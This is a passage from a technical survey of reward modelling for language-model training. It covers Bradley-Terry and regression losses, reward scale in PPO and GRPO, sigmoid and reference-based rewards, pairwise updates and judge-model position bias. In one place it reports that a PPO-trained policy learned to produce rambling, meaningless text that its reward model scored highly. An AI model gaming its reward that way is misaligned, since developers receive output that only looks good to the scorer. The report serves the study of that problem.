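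They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. The result matters only when no available model is best on every prompt, which they argue is the normal case. To check this, they tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons the loss was higher than at the start.

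They propose asking people how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one. They then train the reward model, using squared error, so that the difference between its scores for the two answers matches that amount. To put different people's amounts on a common scale, the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person and divides each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Like standardising ratings, this division treats everyone as caring equally overall. The labelers named amounts without paying them, and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

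A model trained on more than 25,000 of these judgments predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. Part of that improvement may come simply from learning the right units, since differences between Bradley-Terry scores are not in dollars.

### When the right order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't require knowing how much better one answer is than another. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling or cubing every score would not change the choice. Sun and colleagues argue from such cases that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that of any two answers, the one with the higher true reward should also get the higher predicted reward.

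Their analysis replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the weaker assumption that raters choose correctly more often as the true difference between two answers grows. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with such raters must also rank answers mostly in their true order. The guarantee requires agreement above 85% on new comparisons, which is demanding given that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

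When a developer trains a policy on average reward, a reward model that ranks answers correctly can still favor the worse policy. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1, and a policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2. If a reward model scores the answers 0, 1.9 and 2, their order is still correct, but the first policy now averages 1.9 and the second still averages 1.2, so the model favors the first. This distortion would be harmless if training could always reach the best answer, but the KL penalty and the policy's limits often prevent that.

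If only the order of the answers matters, a developer can use a simpler training method. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, with one answer labelled a winner and the other a loser. A classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a typical opponent, rather than a particular one as in the Bradley-Terry model. The method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, but each label depends partly on luck, because a mediocre answer is labelled a winner if its opponent happened to be terrible.

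The researchers compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters and added noise that made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. They scored each method by the true reward of the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model, which did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

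The simulated raters chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so a poor match between formula and raters cannot explain the loss. The result may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because the experiment used small networks and decision trees trained on fixed numerical summaries of the text, while developers usually train the whole language model. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not have revealed any harm from distorted gaps between them.

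### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be applied to answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues propose asking raters whether one answer is better for its prompt than another answer is for a different prompt. Such comparisons would put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, leaving one arbitrary constant for the whole reward model instead of one per prompt.

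Their main argument is that raters label pairs more accurately, on average, when the two answers respond to different prompts. Two answers from the same policy to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters frequently choose the wrong one. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve and raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, comparing across prompts raises this to 72.5%. They prove that comparing across prompts never lowers average accuracy if quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape for every prompt and if accuracy rises with the quality difference at a decreasing rate.

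In their simulations, 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than 40,000 same-prompt ones. The advantage was largest when the two answers to the same prompt were close in quality, such as the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. It mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly chosen pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so an ordinary dataset might benefit. The reward models were again tested on choosing among answers to a single prompt, so the improvement did not come only from learning which prompts tend to get good answers.

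The simulated rater is the weak point. A reward model scores every answer, so it can always compare a poem with a tax calculation, but people may have no settled view of which is better, or may judge the prompts instead of the answers. If the simulated rater was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as many reward models are, its ranking of answers across prompts was partly arbitrary too. Human raters would have to make the same comparisons to show whether the labels become more accurate.

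### Fitting scores or fitting differences

Sometimes a developer already has a number for every answer and can choose whether to train on the numbers or on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a theory paper from September 2026, ask when differences give better results. They assume that the average score of answer y to prompt x has two parts:

reward(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

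The reward model can represent f, which depends on the answer. The other part, b, is the same for every answer to a prompt and can take any form. For example, a hard prompt might lower the scores of all its answers, or one harsh person might have rated them all. If different people rated answers to the same prompt, their severity would not fit this equation and would not cancel.

Score regression minimizes the squared error on each score. Difference regression minimizes the squared error on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so b cancels. It uses both the size and the direction of each difference, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction.

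b can mislead score regression. Suppose a reward model's only input is the number of steps an answer explains. One prompt has answers with 1 and 2 steps, which score 4 and 5. A harder prompt has answers with 3 and 4 steps, which score 1 and 2. Within each prompt, an extra step adds a point, but the best straight line through all four scores falls by a point per step because the longer answers belong to the harder prompt. A model trained on the scores would therefore give the worse answer a higher reward on both prompts, while one trained on the differences would rank the answers correctly.

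For a finite set of candidate reward models, Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of each method, after subtracting each prompt's average. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates, the limits are:

scores: misfit + (F² + F × R) / prompts + σ² / answers

differences: F² / prompts + (σ² + F × R) / answers

Here F is the largest score that any candidate gives, R is the largest possible reward and σ² is the variance of the noise. "Prompts" and "answers" are the numbers of prompts and answers in the data. The misfit is the error that remains because no candidate can reproduce b, and more data does not reduce it. Difference regression also improves the F × R term, which then shrinks with the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts. A smaller upper limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error, but the paper also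 constructs a case in which score regression keeps choosing worse answers while difference regression almost always finds the best ones.

For reward models that compute a weighted sum of features, neither absolute scores nor differences between scores are always better. Taking differences discards the information in the overall level of the scores. This matters when the policy nearly always writes the same kind of answer to a given prompt, because the data then contain few same-prompt pairs with different kinds of answer. Absolute scores from other prompts may still show what another kind of answer would be worth.

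The paper tests this trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight sampled answers per prompt, where the less common kind of answer appeared 2% of the time. With no prompt-level shift, score regression lost 0.004 less reward per prompt than difference regression. Difference regression lost 0.019 less when the shift was half as large as the useful signal, and 0.25 less when the shift was twice as large as the signal. Score regression had a large advantage only when the less common kind of answer never appeared.

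An experiment with real text also favours differences, but only with a lot of data per prompt. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They trained simple linear models on either the scores or the differences, then used each model to choose the best answer to each of 200 new prompts. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, training on differences worked better for all three sets of scores. With 512, it cut the lost reward by between 9.7% and 24%. Few projects could collect 64 human ratings per prompt, so the result applies mainly to scores from models or programs. In a further test on competition mathematics, a search guided by the Bradley-Terry loss solved 16 problems out of 100, against 15 for score regression. With a small neural network in place of the linear model, the figures were 13 and 10,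 and both gaps are small enough that they could easily be chance.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair test of human ratings against human comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair of answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They first rated both answers, then said which was better and by how much, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

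The two kinds of judgment agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues had found far more disagreement, but in their main experiment different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, whereas here the same people gave both while looking at both answers. Comparisons still added detail, because raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

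The researchers trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter language model on these judgments. Besides the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, they tried two versions that use the strength of preference, m. The margin version subtracts m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

The scaled version multiplies the loss by m:

loss = −m log σ(gap)

If raters judge one answer much better than another and the model scores it only 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Both losses give strong preferences more weight, but the margin loss also heavily penalises a model that ranks the answers correctly with too small a gap. The table gives results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

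| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry, direction only | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Regression beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1.5 points, but the scaled loss, which uses the strength of preference, trailed regression by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of format matters less than using all the information in the judgments. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because the team selected each model's best saved version by its RewardBench score. They also later found 42 training prompts that overlapped with the test, and removing them lowered the top score from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the gap between regression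 and the scaled loss.

Both formats also had more favorable conditions in this experiment than they would in ordinary data collection. Annotators saw both answers when rating them, which probably made the ratings more consistent than separate ratings would have been. For the comparisons, the team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the others. If three people slightly preferred A and two thought B much better, the dataset would record a slight preference for A. RewardBench checks only the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure any advantage regression has in producing scores that mean the same thing across prompts.

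The best result came from training on both kinds of data at once, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their network has two outputs. They train one on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other by regression to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The outputs share all the earlier layers, so each kind of data can improve the features that both use.

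Joint training on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised a 2-billion-parameter model's RewardBench scores from 64.2 to 71.0 for the Bradley-Terry output and from 55.8 to 65.4 for the average of the ratings output. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratings output's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum average rating, but that minimum can be too low to be useful.

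The joint model in these tests learned from more data than either of the models it beat, so the improvement may come as much from the extra examples as from combining the two losses. Wang and colleagues kept the answers the same. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the judgments, they repeated their best training method with comparisons derived from the ratings instead of people's direct choices. The score fell from 93.7 to about 92.9, no better than regression alone. This suggests that the gain came from what raters noticed when they compared the answers, not from the Bradley-Terry loss.

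## What policy optimisation does with the scale of the reward

A Bradley-Terry reward model can score every answer to one prompt 100 points above every answer to another, and the gaps between its scores widen when raters agree more. Ideally, neither the offset between prompts nor the size of the gaps would affect training, because neither changes which answer to a prompt is better. Both affect PPO. GRPO removes their effect by design, but it can then make updates as large for tiny differences between answers as for large ones.

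### Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt

Suppose the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer half the time and the Zuma answer the other half, with rewards of 1.2 and −0.3, and the critic's baseline is 0.5. The log-odds of the Ramaphosa answer are then enough to describe the policy on this prompt. Each sampled answer pushes the log-odds by half its advantage, upwards for Ramaphosa and downwards for Zuma, so a negative advantage for the Zuma answer also raises them. Now suppose both rewards increase by 10 and the critic stays the same.

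| | Ramaphosa: advantage | Push towards Ramaphosa | Zuma: advantage | Push towards Ramaphosa | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 10 added to both | 10.7 | 5.35 | 9.2 | −4.60 | 0.375 |

Adding the same constant to every answer's reward does not change the average policy update. As Shen and colleagues explain in their survey of policy optimisation, an answer can only become more likely if others become less likely, so the updates from a constant reward cancel out on average.

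But training uses samples, and the constant cancels only when the sample is balanced. If a batch of eight answers contains three Ramaphosa answers and five Zuma answers, the original rewards give an average push of 0.38. The shifted rewards give −0.87, which makes the wrong answer more likely. PPO's step limit causes another problem when PPO takes several steps on the same batch. Once the Ramaphosa answer's probability has risen by the permitted proportion, its push stops, but further steps can still raise the Zuma answer's probability because the shift has made its advantage positive too.

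The problem disappears if the critic learns to predict 10.5 for this prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well can lead PPO to different updates if both runs start with the same critic. The critic has to learn each prompt's arbitrary reward level, which doesn't help in choosing between answers. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) copy the initial critic from the reward model, so it probably starts with rough information about those levels.

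Standardising advantages across a whole batch is also common, but it removes only a constant that all prompts share. If the critic predicts the same value for the cooking answers scored 2 and 1 and the tax answers scored 102 and 101, the standardised advantages are −0.99 and −1.01 for the cooking answers and 1.01 and 0.99 for the tax answers. The policy learns to avoid both cooking answers and repeat both tax answers, but learns almost nothing about which answer in each pair is better.

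Without a critic, GRPO removes any constant added to the rewards by subtracting the group's mean reward from each one. Adding c to every reward r also adds c to the mean, so r − mean is unchanged. This holds exactly for every sampled group, even if the constant differs between prompts.

### Multiplying every reward by a constant

If a developer doubles every reward and the critic adjusts, PPO's advantages double as well. On its own, this acts mostly like a higher learning rate. But the KL penalty doesn't double, so the policy can now move further from the starting model for the same cost. With a multiplier k, the penalised reward is

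k × r − β × log-ratio = k × (r − (β / k) × log-ratio)

where the log-ratio is log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Doubling the rewards therefore changes the trade-off in the same way as halving β.

The effect can be large. For the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, the odds of one answer over another are

final odds = starting odds × e^(score gap / β)

In the earlier example, the score gap was 0.85 with hurried raters and 2.94 with careful ones. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.3 in the first case and by 19 in the second. A developer who switches to the careful raters without changing β in effect weakens the KL penalty on such pairs by a factor of about 3.5. Adding a constant to both scores has no effect because the gap stays the same.

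Under GRPO, multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies the standard deviation by the same constant, so the advantages don't change. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) also notes that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total unless the rewards are all equal. Each prompt therefore gets the same total weight, however far apart the rewards for its answers are.

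The effect of standardising on the KL penalty depends on where the developer applies the penalty. If the penalty is part of the reward before standardising, doubling the original rewards still acts like halving β. If it is a separate term, as in DeepSeek's version, doubling the rewards changes nothing, but the penalty's strength varies between prompts. Measured in reward points, it is roughly β times the group's standard deviation. The penalty is weakest for a prompt whose answers all have nearly the same score, so the policy can move a long way from the starting model to gain a hundredth of a point.

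### Tiny differences at full size

Suppose a scorer gives the four answers in one group 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, and those in another group 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.007 and 0.21. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, although the differences in the second group are 30 times as large.

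Suppose the scorer's results for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The scores of four equally good answers would then typically have a standard deviation of about 0.008, slightly more than in the first group. The first group's scores are therefore no evidence that any of its answers is better than the others, and the update from them is mostly or entirely noise. In the second group, the noise is about a twentieth of the spread and hardly matters.

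Random noise favours no particular answer, so over many groups its pushes tend to cancel, but until then they make the policy wander. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the squared error of GRPO's update has a lower limit proportional to

noise variance / (number of answers × reward variance)

A standard deviation 30 times smaller means a reward variance 900 times smaller, which raises this limit by a factor of 900 if the noise and everything else stay the same.

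A scalar reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors don't average out over repeated scoring. If it adds 0.01 to the score of any answer with a bulleted list, and the answers are otherwise equal, GRPO will reward lists as strongly as if the gap were large, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based game. Agents earned 10 points for success, none for failure, and a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed only because of the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions, and standardising magnified these differences. With a bonus coefficient of either 0.1 or 0.01, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of the tasks, while learning to predict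 their observations almost perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

Implementations add a small number to the standard deviation, but only to avoid dividing by zero. Wang's experiments used one millionth. Adding 0.05 instead would cut the outer advantages in the first group to 0.18 and leave those in the second at 1.14. The scale of the rewards would then matter again, because the developer would have to choose the added number to suit the scorer.

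Enlarging small differences in score is useful when they reflect real differences in quality. A scorer might give all good answers scores within a narrow range and still rank them reliably. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes use of information that would otherwise have little influence. A narrow range is a problem only if the scorer's errors are not correspondingly small. The ArenaRL project, covered in the section after next, measured how compressed scores can become.

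### Ranking has the same problem

Replacing scores with ranks doesn't shrink these updates. If tied answers share a rank, both groups above become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which standardise to the same −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the ranking method doesn't allow ties, it must separate the two middle answers, perhaps arbitrarily. With two answers per prompt, GRPO already behaves like a ranking, because the higher-scored answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between their scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's reward term then becomes a pairwise-preference objective.

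Comparisons therefore help with near-ties only if they order close answers more accurately than subtracting two scores does. Suppose two answers' true scores differ by 0.01 and each measured score has independent noise of 0.01. Subtracting the measured scores gives the right order about 76% of the time. A judge that compares both answers directly and is right 85% of the time would improve the training signal, but one that is right 65% of the time would make it worse. A judge can also report a probability instead of a winner, with a value near 0.5 marking a near-tie. Standardising within the group removes this information too, since win probabilities of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 have the same advantages as the scores above.

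There is some evidence that reading both answers together helps a reward model. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models at ByteDance that read two answers together with ones that score each answer separately.

| Test data | Reading both answers | Scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Different from the training data | 74.4% | 70.9% |

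The pairwise model's figures average its verdicts over both orders of the answers. On the second dataset, its accuracy with one of the two orders was only 70.5%, no better than scoring each answer separately. On RewardBench, an easier test, the two models were about equal. The results don't separate close pairs from obvious ones. The pairwise model also differs in predicting the word "yes" or "no" instead of producing a scalar score.

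### Subtracting a reference answer's score

One way to make PPO ignore the arbitrary level of each prompt is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several answers from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins, score them, and subtract their average:

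contrastive reward = r(x, y) − average of r(x, reference answers)

The constant that a prompt adds to the reward of all its responses cancels before the reward reaches the critic. Under GRPO, subtracting a fixed reference score would change nothing, because subtracting the group mean already removes any constant shared by the group's responses.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with contrastive rewards and compared them with ordinary PPO on about 100 prompts per task. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. On prompts about avoiding harm, contrastive rewards won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness, the paper reports 58% wins and 35% losses in one table, but 48% and 29.5% in another. A version based on a Mistral model scored 6.90 out of 10 on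 MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.88 for PPO. The method seems to help, but these results don't establish by how much.

With one reference answer, contrastive rewards led PPO by about 3 percentage points on both helpfulness and summarisation. The lead grew to 18.5 points on helpfulness and 28 on summarisation with five. A single answer can be unusually good or bad, so its score is a noisy baseline. Shen and colleagues also found that contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the starting model's answers had low scores, and concluded that the method helps with difficult prompts. But some of those prompts may have had low scores only because the level of the scores on each prompt is arbitrary.

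Subtracting a reference doesn't fix the scale of the rewards. The team first divided rewards by their running standard deviation, a common technique in PPO, but the standard deviation kept rising during training, so the rewards shrank and learning slowed. They dropped the division and instead multiplied the contrastive rewards by a factor that restored them to the size of the original rewards.

### Passing the difference through a sigmoid

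Fu and colleagues add one step to this. They apply σ, the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, to the difference:

reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer))

The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. The reward is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and it rises fastest at that point. When the policy's answer leads by 5 points, the reward is 0.993, and increasing the lead to 10 adds less than 0.007. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, where reward models are least reliable. In these experiments, the reward model's estimates predicted an outside judge's preferences fairly well up to about 0.8 and poorly above that.

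Applying the sigmoid directly to the raw score, without the reference, worked much worse, probably in part because raw scores have an arbitrary level that varies between prompts. If all answers to a prompt score around −15, the sigmoid maps them all close to zero.

In the main test, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. After one pass over the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with sigmoid rewards, 67.0% with rewards rescaled to between their running minimum and maximum, and 0.1% with ordinary PPO, whose policy had learned to write rambling or meaningless text that the reward model scored highly. Ordinary PPO was a weak baseline because it used a very small KL penalty, and in a separate test a larger penalty also improved the win rate. According to the paper, sigmoid rewards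 barely improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly make it less important to stop training at the right moment.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell late in training with either reward, to about 62% with the sigmoid reward and 52% with the ordinary one. On a Qwen model, the ordinary reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

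Standardising also undoes the sigmoid's flattening. If four answers lead the reference by 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5 points, the sigmoid compresses their rewards to between 0.9975 and 0.9994. GRPO then standardises these to −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11, so the policy still has a strong incentive to pursue the highest score. Wang likewise objects to relying on bounded rewards because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the limit.

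### Dropping the division

The simplest repair for GRPO is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". For the mathematical questions they considered, whose answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a related method, DAPO, which discards groups where every answer has the same reward. Exact ties are rare with graded scores, so DAPO's rule would keep most groups with nearly equal scores.

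A compromise is to divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. The table applies each method to the two groups from the earlier example, treating them as a complete batch and calculating its standard deviation after subtracting each group's mean.

| Method | Scores 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86 | Scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
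| Subtract the mean only | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.3, 0, 0, 0.3 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | −0.07, 0, 0, 0.07 | −2.0, 0, 0, 2.0 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can matter more for graded scores than for right-or-wrong rewards. For right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that the division can change the relative weight of two groups, each containing both right and wrong answers, by at most a factor of 1.51. Graded scores have no such limit. If a judge gives seven answers a 7 and one an 8, the answer with the 8 gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones.

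Experiments fit this pattern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a Bradley-Terry-style reward did better without the division. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on a creative-writing test rose from 61.1 to 68.1. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division in a test with graded rewards, although a higher reward does not guarantee better answers. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the advantages, which changes the effective learning rate and the balance with any KL penalty, so these gains may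 not come only from smaller noise.

Many implementations still divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards by default, according to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). Without this division, the scale of the rewards matters again, and prompts with large score gaps dominate training. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, those are the prompts where raters agree on which response is better, even if the difference is trivial. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead removes the overall scale but keeps this imbalance between prompts.

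### Updating on pairs

A developer can build the comparison into the policy update instead of changing the reward. Pairwise PPO (P3O), introduced by Wu and colleagues, samples two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. It starts from the ordinary policy update with the policy's average reward as the baseline, and estimates that average from the second answer instead of training a critic.

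Write r₁ and r₂ for the two scores, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ for each answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. One version limits the change in each answer separately. For the first answer, it maximises

min(w₁ × ρ₁, w₁ × clip(ρ₁, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where w₁ = (r₁ − r₂) × ρ₂

The function clip keeps its first argument between the other two, and ε sets the step limit. The second answer has the same objective with the subscripts swapped, and the algorithm averages the two objectives. The algorithm treats the weight w₁ as a constant when it calculates the update.

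The other version limits the change in the two answers' relative probability, D = log(π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)). With D₀ as its value when the policy sampled the pair, the objective is

min(w × D, w × clip(D, D₀ − ε, D₀ + ε)), where w = (r₁ − r₂) × ρ₁ × ρ₂

At the first step both ratios are 1, so the weight w equals the gap between the two scores. For the South African answers the gap is 1.5, and adding the same number to both scores, such as 10, doesn't change it. Two nearly tied answers, scored 0.86 and 0.85, have a weight of only 0.01. Doubling the scores doubles the weight, however, so the method still depends on the scale of the reward.

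Pairwise PPO closely resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. A textbook overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. In a group of two, that baseline is the other answer's reward, so the two methods update the policy in the same direction before any step limit applies.

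Wu and colleagues tested Pairwise PPO on summarisation and question answering, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On question answering, it reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. A version of DPO trained on fresh answers reached a slightly higher reward but moved further from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to Pairwise PPO's 45.4% of the time. Pairwise PPO also drops the critic and updates on whole answers rather than token by token, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain over PPO came from ignoring arbitrary reward levels.

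### Pairwise-RL: comparing the texts themselves

All of these repairs start from separate scores. ByteDance's Pairwise-RL instead gives a judge model the policy's answer and a reference answer, or anchor, and the judge outputs "yes" or "no" to whether one is better. The researchers choose the anchor before training by sampling several answers from the starting model and keeping the one that a scalar reward model scores highest.

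Xu and colleagues trained the judge on about 262,000 human comparisons. To reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, they included each pair in both orders and added a penalty for inconsistent verdicts. During policy training, the reward is the judge's probability that the policy's answer is better than the anchor, averaged over both orders. An answer identical to the anchor therefore gets exactly 0.5. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so it flattens out for clear wins, as the sigmoid reward does.

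Pairwise-RL keeps PPO's critic, which can't tell how hard the anchor is to beat unless it sees the anchor. The researchers worried that showing the critic information that the policy lacks would bias the updates. In principle it need not, because the anchor is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the policy's answer, so a baseline can use it. Showing the critic the anchor gave better results on five of six groups of tasks, including 39.5 against 36.8 on reasoning. The alternative trained the critic on a scalar model that imitated the judge, and this imitation lost accuracy.

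In the main experiment, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. On public tests, it gained 3.0 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 2.4 on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. It lost 1.5 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The two systems differ in the reward model, the use of an anchor and the limit on the reward, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

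The choice of anchor affected the results too. In tests on a smaller model, the overall score was 39.2 when the anchor was a single random answer, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score was lower with 50 because the scalar reward model's top choice was no longer reliable among so many candidates. More surprisingly, using the worst of five answers gave 40.1, better than a random one. They think this is because random anchors vary more in quality from prompt to prompt, so the same win probability can mean a good answer on one prompt and a mediocre one on another.

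## Judge models that score one answer or choose between two

A judge model can score each answer alone or compare two at a time, as in Pairwise-RL. Either way, the developer has to turn the judge's text into a number. A judge's scores tend to bunch together, and its comparisons tend to depend on which answer comes first.

### From text to a number

A prompt for absolute scoring contains the user's request, one answer, a standard to apply and a scale. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told a judge model to check an answer against each formatting instruction in turn, ignore its length, and score it from 1 to 7.

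The developer could take the number that the judge writes. But a language model gives a probability to every possible next word, including each score, and averaging over those probabilities keeps more of the information:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to scores of 5, 6 and 7 for one answer, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the probability-weighted scores are 5.9 and 6.2.

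Ties are common because most answers from a competent policy belong in the same part of the scale, and allowing decimals only partly helps. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets its judge give any score from 0.0 to 10.0, using a guide with five bands, such as 6 to 8 for a mostly accurate answer with minor issues. The judge still gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging the scores from two sampled evaluations of each answer reduced the rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Ties matter because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all have the same reward.

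Using one judge model for every answer avoids differences in severity between raters, but its scores can still depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six open-weight judges for this by rotating the order so that each score or criterion appears equally often in every position.

For a comparison, the prompt shows the judge model two answers labelled A and B and asks it to reply A, B or C, where C means a tie. Tripathi and colleagues run the comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. They read the probabilities of the three letters and combine the results into one verdict.

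### Position bias

Because of position bias, developers ask the judge to compare the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept the verdict if it is the same in both orders and record a tie if it isn't.

If a judge outputs probabilities, a developer can instead average them across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives the second answer a 0.8 chance of being better and, after the swap, gives the new second answer a 0.6 chance. These add up to 1.4 rather than 1, which shows a bias towards the second position. The answer that was originally second has a 0.8 chance in one order and 0.4 in the other, so its average is 0.6. Averaging removes the bias completely if position adds the same amount to the second answer's probability in both orders.

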